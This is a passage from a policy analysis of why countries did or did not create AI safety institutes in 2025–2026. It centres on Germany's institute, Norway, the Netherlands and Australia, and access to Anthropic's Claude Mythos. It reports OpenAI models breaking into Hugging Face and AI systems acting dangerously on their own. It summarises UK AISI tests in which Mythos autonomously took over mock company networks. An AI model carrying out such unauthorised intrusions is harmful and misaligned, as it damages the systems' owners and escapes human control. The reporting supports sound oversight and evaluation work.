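Some Germans had long thought this insufficient. Kira, a centre that studies AI risks, used a 2025 entry in the parliament's lobbying register, *AI Security Institute*, to call for an independent scientific institute without regulatory powers. Another opinion in the register that year argued that such a body would become the government's main adviser on AI, and credited the UK AISI with helping to make Britain the third most important power in global AI policy. In October 2025, researchers proposed a design for a German institute.

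Loss of control had also already come up in Berlin. Members of the right-wing AfD asked about experiments in which AI systems had behaved dangerously on their own, and the federal government (Bundesregierung) replied in July 2025 with *Risiken durch autonomes Verhalten von KI-Systemen* (2025). The government therefore had the idea of an institute, a foreign model to copy and a parliamentary debate about the danger to draw on well before it acted.

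### Claude Mythos and the banks

Wählisch recalls that the question of an institute reached a wider German public through a debate about whether attackers could use Claude Mythos against the country's financial system. Mythos had proved good at finding long-overlooked flaws, and banks run a lot of old software. Germany's savings banks also share a central IT provider, and its cooperative banks share another, so a single flaw in either provider's systems could affect hundreds of banks.

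German officials could tell the banks to install updates and practise for an attack, but they had not helped test the model before its release, so they had to judge the danger from what Anthropic and the British had published. CERTAIN wrote that the release had made the question of a German institute more urgent, and that BSI was already in talks with the ministries for digital affairs and the interior.

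The debate was about a possible attack, and no use of Mythos against a German bank has been confirmed. Stronger defences would help against such an attack, and in July the German cabinet adopted a draft 2027 budget with large increases for BSI. But the finance minister could not learn from better defences whether the next model was more dangerous than Mythos, or how many weeks remained before criminals could use one like it.

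### The decision of 8 June

The National Security Council decided to create the institute on 8 June 2026, two months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Chancellor Friedrich Merz chairs the council, which includes ministers and the heads of security agencies. According to The Daily Tribune's *Germany to create AI safety agency*, the council made the decision after assessing what frontier models meant for German cybersecurity.

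The institute was to pool Germany's capacity to analyse the abilities and risks of modern AI models and to work with similar institutes abroad, according to Die Zeit's *Bundesregierung gründet Sicherheitsinstitut für künstliche Intelligenz* (2026). The Decoder's *Germany's National Security Council greenights an AI Safety Institute* reported that it was also to develop common standards with international partners. The government presented the decision as fulfilling the promise it had made in Seoul in May 2024.

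That promise does not explain why the government acted in June 2026 and not a year earlier. The timing, the public debate and the council's concern with cybersecurity all suggest that Mythos was the immediate cause. The earlier proposals probably made a quick decision possible, because officials did not have to come up with the idea of an institute after the alarm began.

### The first phase

Germany's institute, AISI Deutschland, formally opened in Berlin on 31 August, twelve weeks after the decision. The ministry for digital affairs and the interior ministry set it up together. In its first phase, the institute has what the government calls a "virtual" core, which uses people and equipment at two existing agencies. A spokesperson for the digital ministry had said in early August that this core was already operating.

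BSI handles security, mainly cyber risks, while the Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur), best known for regulating telephone and energy networks, handles safety. Together they examine leading models for cyber abilities and, increasingly, for signs that people could lose control of them, according to invest-in.berlin's *Berlin Gets Germany's New AI Safety Institute* (2026). The Federal Network Agency's work on AI began with its role as Germany's central authority for enforcing the AI Act. That role gives it officials who know AI law, but not the technical capacity of a laboratory.

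The digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, wants the institute to move as fast as the technology. The interior minister, Alexander Dobrindt, stressed that people must be able to keep AI under control. *Germany Launches AI Safety Institute AISI to Assess AI Risks* (2026) reports that the digital ministry also mentioned recent safety incidents and increasingly concrete risks of losing control when it announced the opening. In June the council had been concerned mainly with cybersecurity. The summer's incidents, including the break-in at Hugging Face, appear to have broadened the government's concerns.

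The institute advises the government and has no regulatory powers. It is already in contact with its British and French counterparts and with the EU AI Office. In a second phase, the government wants to expand the institute's capacity and range of subjects. The institute is then meant to assess the opportunities of advanced AI as well as the risks, and to pass on security findings to companies and civil society.

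Several German regions campaigned to host the institute. Bavaria proposed Munich, and the Saarland offered to pay the rent for a time if it came to Saarbrücken, which has two Max Planck institutes and a large research centre for information security. Others suggested Darmstadt, Dresden or Bonn, where BSI has its headquarters. The government chose Berlin to be near the ministries, but only for the first phase. The Saarland intends to try again for the second, so the government may still have to weigh regional policy against the wishes of the specialists it hopes to hire.

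### Staff, money and models

The government has published neither the number of staff nor a budget. The two ministries did not answer a journalist's questions about these when the institute opened, according to *Germany Launches AI Safety Institute AISI to Assess AI Risks*. The government's reply to a parliamentary question eight weeks later showed that it still had no concrete plans for the institute's long-term organisation, staffing or finances. The Bundestag's news service reported the reply on 27 October in *Schrittweiser Ausbau des KI-Sicherheitsinstituts AISI* (2026).

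Bitkom had asked for at least €100 million for the first two years and at least €75 million a year after that, roughly UK AISI's level of funding. It also wanted the government to release the money in stages, and only as the institute hired excellent people. The condition is sensible because a ministry under pressure to spend its budget can fill posts with whoever is available, and a mediocre institute would be unlikely to obtain unreleased models.

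The draft federal budget for 2027 suggests that the money exists. Bitkom's *Der Bundeshaushalt 2027 aus Sicht der digitalen Wirtschaft* (2026) gives these figures for the two main increases at BSI:

| BSI budget item | Draft for 2027 | Change from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist administrative spending | €153.7 million | +€58.4 million |
| Equipment and software for information technology | €93.9 million | +€50.6 million |

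The two increases total €109 million in one year, more than Bitkom wanted for the institute's first two years combined. But Bitkom points out that the budget does not show in detail how BSI will divide the extra money, and BSI has many other new tasks. Some of the money may pay for AI testing, but neither that amount nor the contributions of the digital ministry and the Federal Network Agency have been confirmed.

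Access to models is equally uncertain. In June The Decoder reported that there was no official confirmation that the EU had secured cooperation with Anthropic or OpenAI. ENISA has since obtained two frontier models, but there is no confirmation that AISI Deutschland has received any model before release. It can buy access to models already on sale or download open ones, and a new team could learn a good deal from testing those.

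The structure of the first phase may make it harder to obtain more information from developers, who may hesitate to share secrets with an institute whose staff work for enforcement agencies. The Federal Network Agency can in some cases ask the European Commission to use its powers over a model, and Pralle and colleagues think a developer might fear that information it shared voluntarily would be used in such a request. They suggest giving BSI and the Federal Network Agency only general findings, without confidential details about a particular developer, but this is hard to arrange while the institute consists largely of those two agencies.

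### How broad the remit should be

Bitkom wants the institute to study only frontier models' effects on national security and sovereignty. The institute would leave labour law, consumer protection, data protection and AI ethics to the bodies that already deal with them, and would stay out of industrial policy, such as building data centres. Bitkom calls this narrow remit "mission discipline" and expects it to protect the institute from political pressure.

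The association has an interest in the matter because its members include nearly all the large global technology companies, and companies generally prefer visits from scientists to inspections by another regulator. But its argument does not depend on that interest. A team of thirty could not examine hiring software, medical devices, police cameras and frontier models and do any of it well. Even the "narrow" remit, which includes biological weapons, manipulation and loss of control, is wider than the cybersecurity concerns behind the council's decision in June.

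Researchers from DFKI, Germany's main public–private AI research centre, want the institute to also cover privacy, ethics, human oversight, and the use of AI at work and in healthcare, public services and law enforcement. DFKI's Kristian Kersting, Kevin Baum and Patrick Schramowski developed a concept for a German institute with colleagues from Oxford, Freiburg and the information security centre CISPA. Baum describes an umbrella organisation with links to standards bodies, frontier laboratories, industry, universities, BSI and the Federal Network Agency, rather than another isolated centre. According to CERTAIN, its guiding principle is to enable AI, not slow it down.

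This broader design has a practical advantage, because more Germans will encounter AI in a job application or a hospital than in an attack with a biological weapon, and knowledge about models is useful in both settings. The danger is that the institute would only coordinate. Baum's roof could connect good laboratories without employing anyone who can test a frontier model, and it would then fail the staff test for a dedicated institute. One compromise would be to build a small testing team first and let other agencies use its expertise, which Bitkom also proposes for subjects outside the core remit.

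Neither design specifies what should happen after the testers find something dangerous. The institute cannot order a developer to change a model. Wählisch fears that it could do impressive research that has no effect, so he wants the government to decide in advance which authority can demand a correction, when BSI, the Federal Network Agency or the EU AI Office must get involved, and when to tell the public.

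But each requirement that testers report their findings gives developers another reason to withhold their models. The government could reduce this problem by agreeing with each developer before testing that the testers will report dangers above a stated threshold and keep the other results confidential. If a developer refused even these terms, the government would learn something about how that developer intended to deal with a serious finding.

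### A new institute or a new name?

Critics could say that Germany has merely given two existing agencies a new name. The institute's staff come from BSI and the Federal Network Agency, it has no settled legal form, and nobody has published a separate budget for it. But BSI's own account of its work before 2026 contains nothing like a programme for testing frontier models before release, so a machine-written summary on Die Zeit's website goes too far in saying that BSI had been doing the institute's tasks all along.

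The name does reflect some real changes. Two agencies now have a joint task that covers loss of control, which BSI's older work on AI security hardly touched. Foreign institutes have a German counterpart, and parliament can ask what the institute has found. The government has also publicly committed to a second phase, so stopping here would be embarrassing.

By December 2026, though, AISI Deutschland resembled France's INESIA more than Britain's institute. It has the task of a dedicated institute, but its staff belong to other organisations. Britain hired people with long experience at the leading AI companies within 81 days. AISI Deutschland opened 84 days after the council's decision, and it is unconfirmed whether it had hired anyone from outside by then. The critics will have been right if the second phase only gives the same two agencies more tasks, rather than bringing a budget, a law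 on pay and a technical head whom developers respect.

### The Dutch prime minister and the November vision

In June 2026 the Dutch cabinet promised to follow developments in AI and adjust its policy. By September Prime Minister Rob Jetten supported an AI safety institute, preferably one built with France, Britain and Germany. In between, OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, members of parliament had asked about the incidents, and Germany had opened its own institute. It is unconfirmed which of these events persuaded him, but together they made the cabinet's June position harder to defend.

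Jetten's preference for a joint institute makes sense for a country of 18 million people. The partners could share the cost, recruit from a larger pool of specialists and negotiate with developers as a group. But the three partners' approaches have little in common. Britain has an established testing staff and is outside the EU, France coordinates existing organisations, and Germany has not decided what kind of legal body it wants. A joint institute would therefore depend heavily on British staff at first. It would also need rules on which country's secrets its staff may see, and Dutch officials would probably still have to test their classified systems themselves.

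In November the cabinet published its vision for AI, which included €120 million for a European AI project but promised only to study the idea of an institute. Prime Minister Jetten's support had suggested a much stronger commitment. The cabinet did not reject the idea, and a study is a reasonable first step when the form, partners and cost are all undecided. But at the start of December the Netherlands had no institute and no published budget for one.

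An advisory report was due in December 2026, and as of 5 December its publication had not been confirmed. It could help the cabinet most by comparing a joint institute with a small Dutch team that works closely with foreign counterparts, since the Dutch team would not have to wait for the German government to settle its plans.

### Australia's reversal

Australia had no institute when it signed the Seoul statement in May 2024. It announced one in November 2025 and planned to open it in early 2026. The opening date, staff and budget are unconfirmed.

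The National AI Plan of December 2025 may help explain why Australia announced an institute when it did. In the plan, the government gave up the mandatory guardrails it had been considering. An institute allowed it to say that it was watching the most advanced models without imposing a new AI law on companies. It is unconfirmed whether ministers saw the institute as a replacement for the guardrails, but they settled the two questions within weeks of each other. Mythos cannot have changed the government's mind, because Anthropic announced the model more than four months after Australia announced its institute. The Seoul commitment doesn't explain the timing either, since a year and a half passed before the government acted on it.

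Germany and Australia chose the same kind of body in different circumstances. The German government acted after a foreign model had alarmed the public and German security officials, whereas the Australian government faced no comparable emergency and was deciding how lightly to regulate. The Dutch cabinet has faced similar alarm, and Prime Minister Jetten wants an institute, but the cabinet had not committed to building one by the time it published its vision in November.

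## Which reasons fit the record of who built an institute

A government without a testing body could give four reasons: a limited budget, the EU's responsibility for models, a preference for spending on industry, and doubt that AI will cause a catastrophe. A sensible reason may still not be why a particular government built nothing. If one of the four mattered in practice, its effect should be visible in which countries have an institute and in what made other governments change their minds.

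| Reason | Countries that should have an institute | What should change a government's mind |
|---|---|---|
| Limited budget | Large or rich ones | More money, or a cheaper design |
| EU responsibility for models | Those outside the EU | Signs that the EU AI Office cannot do the work |
| Industry first | Those that put regulation before rapid adoption | A turn away from growth policy |
| Doubt about catastrophe | Those whose leaders say they fear one | Alarming events or new evidence |

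### Size and EU membership

Of the 23 advanced democracies in the status table for December 2026, 11 have more than 25 million people. Seven of these have a dedicated institute, and France has a borderline body. The other three are Italy, Spain and Poland. None of the 12 smaller countries is known to have an institute, although the Dutch government is studying the idea.

The dividing line is population, not wealth, so this supports the budget explanation less than it first appears to. Norway and Switzerland are richer per head than Britain or Japan. The agency that Sweden's AI Commission proposed would have cost about €2.6 million a year, which any of the 12 could afford. Size probably also matters because a large country has more specialists to recruit, a market that developers care about, and leaders who are invited to more summits.

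EU membership also seems to make a difference. Six of the 11 countries outside the EU have an institute, but only one of the 12 member states does, or two if France is counted. The three large democracies without one, Italy, Spain and Poland, are all members. The AI Act may explain this by making national testing look unnecessary, but it is unconfirmed whether any minister in those three countries has given that reason. The Act cannot explain why Switzerland, New Zealand, Israel and Taiwan, which are outside the EU, have no institute.

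### Switzerland and Singapore

Singapore, which falls outside the definition of an advanced democracy used here, is a useful comparison for Switzerland because both are small, very rich and outside the EU. Singapore designated an existing university research centre as its AI safety institute. Switzerland could have done the same with the universities and supercomputing centre that built the Apertus model.

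Money therefore can't explain the difference, and neither can industrial policy, since Singapore is at least as eager as Switzerland to attract technology companies. One clear difference is that in Seoul in May 2024, Singapore backed the network of institutes and Switzerland did not. Switzerland's slow, consensus-based politics may also have played a part, but there is no known proposal for an institute that they could have delayed.

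### Australia and New Zealand

Australia and New Zealand both import their AI models and prefer light regulation. They also share intelligence with Britain, Canada and the United States in the Five Eyes partnership, and New Zealand is the only one of the five without an institute.

New Zealand's preference for adoption is a weak explanation for its lack of an institute, since Australia put growth first and still announced one. Size is a better explanation, because Australia has about five times as many people. But Singapore has an institute and a population close to New Zealand's, and New Zealand could have afforded a team in an existing university. Its government may expect its four intelligence partners to share what they find. That would be a good reason for a small country, though it is unconfirmed whether ministers considered it.

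### Norway and Sweden

Norway and Sweden have similar incomes and public services, but only Sweden belongs to the EU. If the EU AI Office's powers had kept Sweden from building an institute, Norway should have built one sooner. But Norway had no testing body either when Sweden's AI Commission made its proposal in 2024, and its first plans for a national AI body were for something other than testing.

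In *Paving the way for safe and innovative use of AI in Norway* (2025), Norway's Ministry of Digitalisation and Public Governance presented KI Norge (AI Norway) as part of the national system for applying the EU's AI Act. Norway adopts most of the EU's market law through the European Economic Area, so it could use a weaker version of the EU argument. This makes the comparison with Sweden less clean than it first appears.

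KI Norge, a hub within the Norwegian Digitalisation Agency, was originally meant to help organisations that did not know whether they could legally use AI, where to start or how to afford consultants, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Slik blir KI Norge*. *Japanese/Norwegian B2B conference on industrial AI*, a government speech on Regjeringen.no, called a lack of competence the biggest barrier to AI, ahead of technology and regulation. It also promoted six AI research centres and a supercomputer with 17 times the country's previous computing capacity. Up to this point, Norway's policy looked much like Sweden's.

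This changed in the autumn of 2026, when the government's budget proposal for 2027 included NOK 45.1 million for KI Norge, with an extra NOK 30 million for AI safety. The hub would evaluate models and advise on their risks and which models suit which purposes. The extra sum is close to what the Swedish agency would have cost, since the two currencies have similar values. It is also less than a sixth of the NOK 190 million increase proposed for Norway's national security authority, NSM (Røise, 2026, *NSM rustes opp med 190 millioner*).

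The money for evaluation was part of an AI package worth more than NOK 120 million. Dingsør and Lystad (2026), in *Regjeringen må nå gå fra KI-ambisjon til handling*, welcomed the package on behalf of the business association Virke and noted that it would also fund a public health chatbot and the safe introduction of AI in public services. Norway's government proposed to spend more on both adoption and testing in the same budget, which it would have been unlikely to do if it saw the two as competing goals.

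Ruud (2026), in *Hva skal KI Norge kunne vise til om tre år, Micaelsen?*, expects KI Norge to run some tests itself and to take methods, tools and assessments from specialists abroad. Ruud, who heads an AI company, asks what a municipality would learn from KI Norge that it cannot easily find out now. He suggests that if twenty municipalities are considering similar products, one thorough study of a model's weakness could spare the other nineteen the work. This would help buyers, but it is different work from finding a new model's most dangerous capabilities.

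In December 2026, KI Norge still failed the main-task test for an AI safety institute. If parliament adopts the proposal, about two-thirds of KI Norge's 2027 funding will go to safety, which could bring it closer to passing. The number of testers it employs is unconfirmed, and no developer is known to have promised it access to a model before the model's release.

Norway has people who can test models. The research group CAISS did so for a report published by Simula, a Norwegian research laboratory, challenging each model over several rounds. The best open-weight model failed critically in roughly 20% of its answers. In the hardest medical cases, the rate was between 85% and 92% when a user insisted on something untrue. CAISS concluded that system cards, in which developers describe their own models and tests, should not be treated as independent assurance. KI Norge's director, Hans Christian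 Holte, joined the panel that discussed the report. A shortage of specialists may limit how much Norway can test, but it does not explain why the state had no testers.

Three further steps followed within eight days in November:

- On 6 November the digital minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, made the safety of the most advanced models Norway's main priority for its 2027 chairmanship of Nordic-Baltic digital cooperation, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026).
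- On 12 November he signed the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). UK AISI and KI Norge are to share good practice in testing and knowledge of what advanced systems can do. The statement creates no legal obligations and does not mention access to models. The two governments want to follow it with a more specific memorandum, according to Xinhua's *Norway, Britain agree to deepen AI cooperation* (2026).
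- On 13 November the ministry appointed an expert group to assess what AI means for Norway's basic national security interests, as it announced in Digitaliserings- og forvaltningsdepartementet's *Skal vurdere konsekvensen av KI for grunnleggende sikkerhetsinteresser* (2026). The group has eight members and must report by 1 March 2027, according to Teige (2026), in *Norway Weighs AI Threats*.

Jørgenrud (2026) reported in *Biovåpen og løpsk KI under lupen* that the government was taking even the most extreme scenarios seriously, from biological weapons to technology that escapes control. Sweden's two assignments that summer and autumn covered only cybersecurity.

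The two countries have therefore diverged as the EU explanation would suggest. The timing fits that explanation badly, though, because Norway's relationship with the EU did not change in 2026. Sweden's advisers, FOI and RISE, also objected mainly on grounds of duplication and delay, not the Commission's powers.

### Germany before and after June 2026

Comparing Germany in May 2026 with Germany in June removes most of the differences that complicate the other pairs. In May it had the EU's largest economy, a strong cybersecurity agency and no AI safety institute. In June its National Security Council decided to create one. Germany had not become richer, left the EU or given up its industrial ambitions in between.

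The difference was the alarm over Claude Mythos. This fits the fourth explanation, since ministers who had doubted the danger might have taken it more seriously after seeing what the model could do. But they may never have doubted it, and perhaps nobody had raised the question of an institute with the council until Mythos made it urgent. The alarm would have had the same effect in either case, so the German reversal can't show which account is right.

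A shock is not necessary either, since Australia announced its institute before Mythos.

### The call of September 2026

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched an international appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), on 21 September 2026. Its signatories want companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment and give qualified independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and ensure that countries in every region have access to trusted evaluation. They also want UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross agreed capability thresholds.

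The first list had 22 names, from 20 countries and the European Commission. When the Dutch government published the text a day later, the signatories came from 21 countries, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. Which country joined in between is unconfirmed. The 20 on the first list divide as follows:

| Status on 21 September 2026 | Signatory countries |
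|---|---|
| Institute | Australia, Canada, Germany, Singapore |
| Member of the international network, institute unconfirmed | Kenya |
| No known institute | Bahrain, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Latvia, Moldova, Netherlands, Norway, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye, United Arab Emirates |

Only four of the 20 clearly had an institute, counting Australia, whose opening date is unconfirmed. Twelve of the 20 are advanced democracies, and three of those had an institute.

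A state can therefore ask for mandatory testing without having its own testing body. Governments require crash tests for cars without owning a test track, and the signatories did not say that the evaluators had to be civil servants. But someone still has to decide which evaluators are qualified and whether their results are good enough, and a government without technical staff would need help with both.

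The call also weakens the explanation that countries lacked an institute in September 2026 because they doubted that AI posed a serious danger. The leaders of nine advanced democracies without an institute signed a text that warns of serious risks and mentions AI systems that had recently broken into real computers. They did not predict a catastrophe. The launch announcement, Tasavallan presidentti's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), cites the UN secretary-general's view that uncontrolled AI is one of three existential risks facing humanity, but the other leaders signed only the call.

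Their signatures are poor evidence of what their governments believed in 2023 and 2024, when Britain, the United States and Japan were setting up the first institutes. The signatories based their warning on recent incidents, and several were not yet in charge then. Friedrich Merz and Canada's Mark Carney became heads of government in 2025, and Rob Jetten in 2026. The official Dutch position also changed considerably. Twenty-one months after the country's security services had played down the risk of losing control of AI, the prime minister signed a demand that AI remain under human control.

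A missing signature also means little, because several of the governments with the most testing experience had not signed. Stanciuc lists the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India among the non-signatories. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that same week that he wanted to broker his own global AI agreement during the country's G20 presidency.

Komaitis (2026), in *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, reports that more than 30 countries had signed by 13 October. He supports the demand for testing but is wary of a single international overseer, and would prefer many national and regional teams that can check one another's results. His model is the response teams that spread to different countries and industries after the Morris worm disrupted much of the early internet in 1988, and that formed a forum to share information in 1990.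 He does not think every country needs a laboratory for frontier models, but he thinks each should be able to judge how AI will work in its own institutions. The signatories could follow this advice at modest cost, and Norway's plans for KI Norge resemble it.

### What Norway and Finland did next

The two countries that led the call have since acted differently. Norway proposed funding for evaluating models and began work on a new strategy for AI and AI safety. *Norge vil bidra til KI-kontroll* (Urke, 2026) reports that it met with specialists whose advice would also help it follow up on the call.

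Finland has continued mainly through diplomacy. At a meeting in Paris on 9 November, it and other governments, along with researchers and AI companies, promised to check the strongest models for dangerous abilities and to warn one another when something goes seriously wrong (Teige, *Finland's AI Safety Push*, 2026). The meeting's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Ministerie van Buitenlandse Zaken, 2026) states that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone.

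Finland has no known body for testing frontier models and no known budget for one. It takes part in the international network only through the EU, and under the AI Act it leaves the Commission to supervise models. Finland therefore fits the EU explanation better than Norway does. But it is unconfirmed whether the Finnish government has ever cited the AI Office as its reason for having no institute. Its leaders also did not think existing EU powers were enough to control the technology.

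### Developers and summit seats

A government might also build an institute because a major AI developer is based in its country. This reason fits the first two institutes well, since OpenAI and Anthropic are based in the United States and Google DeepMind is based in London. It fits the later ones much less well, because Australia and Singapore import their frontier models and Germany has no developer at the frontier. France has Mistral, a well-known developer, but chose to coordinate existing organisations.

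Participation in the early summits is a better predictor of which countries built an institute than any of the four reasons. Nine of the 23 advanced democracies backed the network of institutes in Seoul. Seven of them now have a dedicated institute, France's body is a borderline case, and Italy has no confirmed institute. None of the other 14 is known to have one.

Some of this fit comes from how the countries were counted. The status table includes Australia, Canada and South Korea partly because they belong to the network, which grew out of the Seoul agreement. Britain, the United States and Japan had their institutes before they went to Seoul, so the promise cannot have caused those. Most of the Seoul signatories also belong to the G7, which makes it hard to separate the effect of attending the summit from that of size.

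Attending a summit did not ensure that a country would build an institute. Switzerland, the Netherlands, Spain, Ireland and Israel signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023, and none is known to have an institute. A specific promise may have more effect because it gives officials a reason to raise the subject again, as Germany's Seoul promise may have done in 2026.

### Refusals and questions that nobody asked

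All these explanations assume that governments without an institute decided not to have one. But in none of the countries compared here is there a publicly known record of a minister considering a proposal for an institute and refusing it with reasons.

Sweden comes closest to a clear case of a government choosing not to build an institute. Its government had a costed proposal for an agency and the objections to it, and left the agency out of its AI strategy without explaining why. This omission is much stronger evidence of a choice than silence would be in a country where nobody had proposed anything, but it does not show what persuaded the ministers.

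Researchers and lobbyists in Germany had proposed an institute by 2025, but it is unconfirmed whether any minister took a position on it before 2026. New Zealand's AI strategy and Switzerland's decision on AI law dealt with other questions. There is no known occasion on which ministers in either country had to decide whether to create a testing body.

Parliamentary records need careful reading for the same reason. In the 2024–25 session, the Norwegian member of parliament Christian Tybring-Gjedde proposed a framework for "AI testing", which Stortinget's *Innstilling fra kommunal- og forvaltningskomiteen* records alongside proposals for an infrastructure fund and a national computing centre. He meant temporary exemptions from existing rules to let organisations try out AI in different sectors. A vote against that would not show whether a member thought Norway should examine frontier models.

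The question of whether to build an institute could easily fail to reach a cabinet, because testing frontier models concerns the ministries for digital affairs, defence, health and justice, and each can reasonably expect another to raise it. A minister who was never asked had no reason for refusing, and any reason they give years later may be an attempt to explain an accident. This would explain why Germany and Norway moved so quickly in 2026, since neither had an earlier refusal to reverse.

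The best explanation for New Zealand and Switzerland is probably that their governments never decided whether to build an institute, and this is also plausible for Germany before 2026. But the explanation is easy to accept too readily, because ministers could have been just as silent if they had settled the question in private.

### Records that would settle the matter

Twenty-three countries are too few to separate causes that overlap as much as size, wealth and summit seats do. Each pair also differs in more than one respect. The results may date quickly, since a Norwegian budget vote or a Dutch decision could move a country to another category within weeks. More comparisons of this kind would help less than the governments' own papers:

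- **Budget bids.** If a ministry asked for testers and the finance ministry refused, money was at least part of the reason. If no ministry asked, the budget explanation fails for that country.
- **Cabinet papers and legal advice.** Advice that cited the Commission's exclusive powers under Article 88 would support the EU explanation. A paper that compared an institute with spending on adoption would show whether ministers saw a choice between them.
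- **Threat assessments from 2023 and 2024.** These would show what ministers had heard about the danger at the time. The published Dutch assessment is a rare example.
- **Parliamentary answers.** They give a dated public reason, but a minister may choose the reason that is easiest to defend.

Sweden and Norway let the public request many official documents, with exceptions for national security. New Zealand publishes most cabinet papers after ministers have made their decisions. The papers behind its AI strategy of July 2025 should show whether officials ever offered ministers an institute as an option, so they are a good place to start.

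## What states without an institute cannot find out for themselves

A government that never considered an institute still has to deal with new models. The release of Claude Mythos in 2026 helps show what such a government lacks, because Anthropic gave the model to a few governments in April and to others only in June or September, and several agencies wrote down what they knew in the meantime.

### Who had Mythos, and on what terms

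When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, it gave the model to roughly 50 organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and Amazon, through Project Glasswing. UK AISI also had the model. It calls its first round of work "pre-deployment testing" and published the results on 13 April, so the testing probably started before the announcement. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 19 April reports that British counterparts of the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, said they had access through the institute.

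The NSA was using the model, and CAISI was reportedly testing it. But Axios reported two days later that CISA, the agency that helps American banks and power plants defend their networks, had only received a briefing from Anthropic. Even in the developer's own country, the main civilian agency for cyber defence had less access to the model than a testing body and an intelligence service.

European agencies mostly had to rely on conversations with Anthropic to learn about its Mythos model. On 11 April the head of Germany's BSI, Claudia Plattner, said that her staff had learned how Mythos worked by talking to its developers but had not been able to test it, according to dpa's *Germany’s cyber agency alarmed by AI tool from the US* (2026). The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* reports that, of the eight European national cyber agencies Politico asked,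 only BSI confirmed even talking with Anthropic. Heise online's *Anthropic* notes that the AI Act did not help because Anthropic had not put the model on the EU market. The Decoder mentions a possible exception in the EU's guidelines, under which a developer's internal use of a model can count as putting it on the EU market if a service in the EU depends on it. It is unconfirmed whether the Commission tried to use this exception.

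On 2 June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. Most of them provide critical infrastructure, and each had to meet the company's security requirements before getting the model, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Tech Newsday's *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos to 150 organizations across 15 countries* lists Sweden, Switzerland, the Netherlands and New Zealand among the countries, along with Canada, Japan and South Korea, which have institutes. The Australian Signals Directorate confirmed that the expansion covered the Australian government (Information Age, *Anthropic gives Mythos AI to Australia's cyber defenders*). B2B News' *The kill switch is real* reports that New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre also received access. It is unconfirmed whether any Swedish, Swiss or Dutch government agency received it.

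Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on 1 June that ENISA would be the first EU body in the programme. Euro-area finance ministers, the European Central Bank and several member states had already demanded access, according to The Next Web. On 12 June, a US export order made Anthropic switch off Mythos 5, a newer version of Mythos, and the more restricted Fable 5. Washington lifted the order on 30 June, but at first only approved American organisations got Mythos 5 back, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*.

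The Commission confirmed ENISA's access to Mythos 5 on 10 September (Newman, 2026, *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*), five months after the first announcement. ENISA may use the model only for defence. An insider cited by Techzine said that neither ENISA nor UK AISI had received the newer Mythos 5.1.

### What the British institute tested

UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* covers two kinds of test. In the simpler kind, called capture the flag, the model has to break into a vulnerable system and retrieve a piece of text that testers have hidden there. On the harder tasks, each model made five attempts on average and could use up to 50 million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) per attempt. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks. No model could complete any of these tasks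 before April 2025.

A real attack requires many such steps in sequence, so the institute also built mock networks, called ranges. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a company's network and takes 32 steps to take over, from initial reconnaissance to full control. The institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. With 100 million tokens per attempt, Mythos Preview took over the whole network in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

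Mythos Preview failed on another range, Cooling Tower, which includes the kind of computers that run industrial machinery. The model got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so the test provided little evidence about whether it could attack machinery.

Both ranges were easier to attack than many real networks. They had no human defenders, the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, and the testers had given it a way in. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once it had access to them. The institute could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended networks.

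UK AISI then received a newer version of Mythos Preview and published the results by 21 May in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. This version solved The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower, which no model had solved before, in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, as did the first version of Mythos Preview.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* explains that early published benchmarks used a weaker internal version of Mythos Preview than the one the companies in Project Glasswing received. The British figures of 13 April therefore apparently understated the model those companies were already using. A ministry that relied on those figures for several weeks would have believed, for example, that no model could get through Cooling Tower.

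### What other governments knew in the same weeks

In its *National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) statement on Anthropic’s Mythos Preview model*, Ireland's cyber security agency said that it had reviewed the published technical material and that the model was unavailable for independent testing. The agency judged that defenders had the advantage for the time being and saw no indication that attackers had anything comparable. It advised organisations to review their equipment and install updates promptly. The advice was sound, but the agency could not check the developer's account of the model.

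New Zealand's cyber centre also relied on Anthropic. Its April guidance cited the company's own report for the model's ability to find unknown flaws and turn them into working attacks, according to Digital Watch's *Frontier AI changes cyber risk calculations, New Zealand warns*. In Sweden, Bridges and Bergh Johnsson also drew on Anthropic's reporting. On 16 April, German banks were discussing the risks with the finance ministry and other authorities, none of which is known to have had the model (Reuters, *German banks examine risks of Anthropic's Mythos with authorities*, 16 April). The central banks of Australia and New Zealand said on 22 April that they were monitoring the release and in contact with other regulators, according to The Star's *Australia working with Anthropic over cybersecurity vulnerabilities* (2026).

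From 13 April, all these governments could read the British results, so they learned the main finding within a week of the announcement. The results for the stronger version took some weeks longer. No published test measured how the model would do against their own hospitals, banks or ministries.

### Possible substitutes for each missing part

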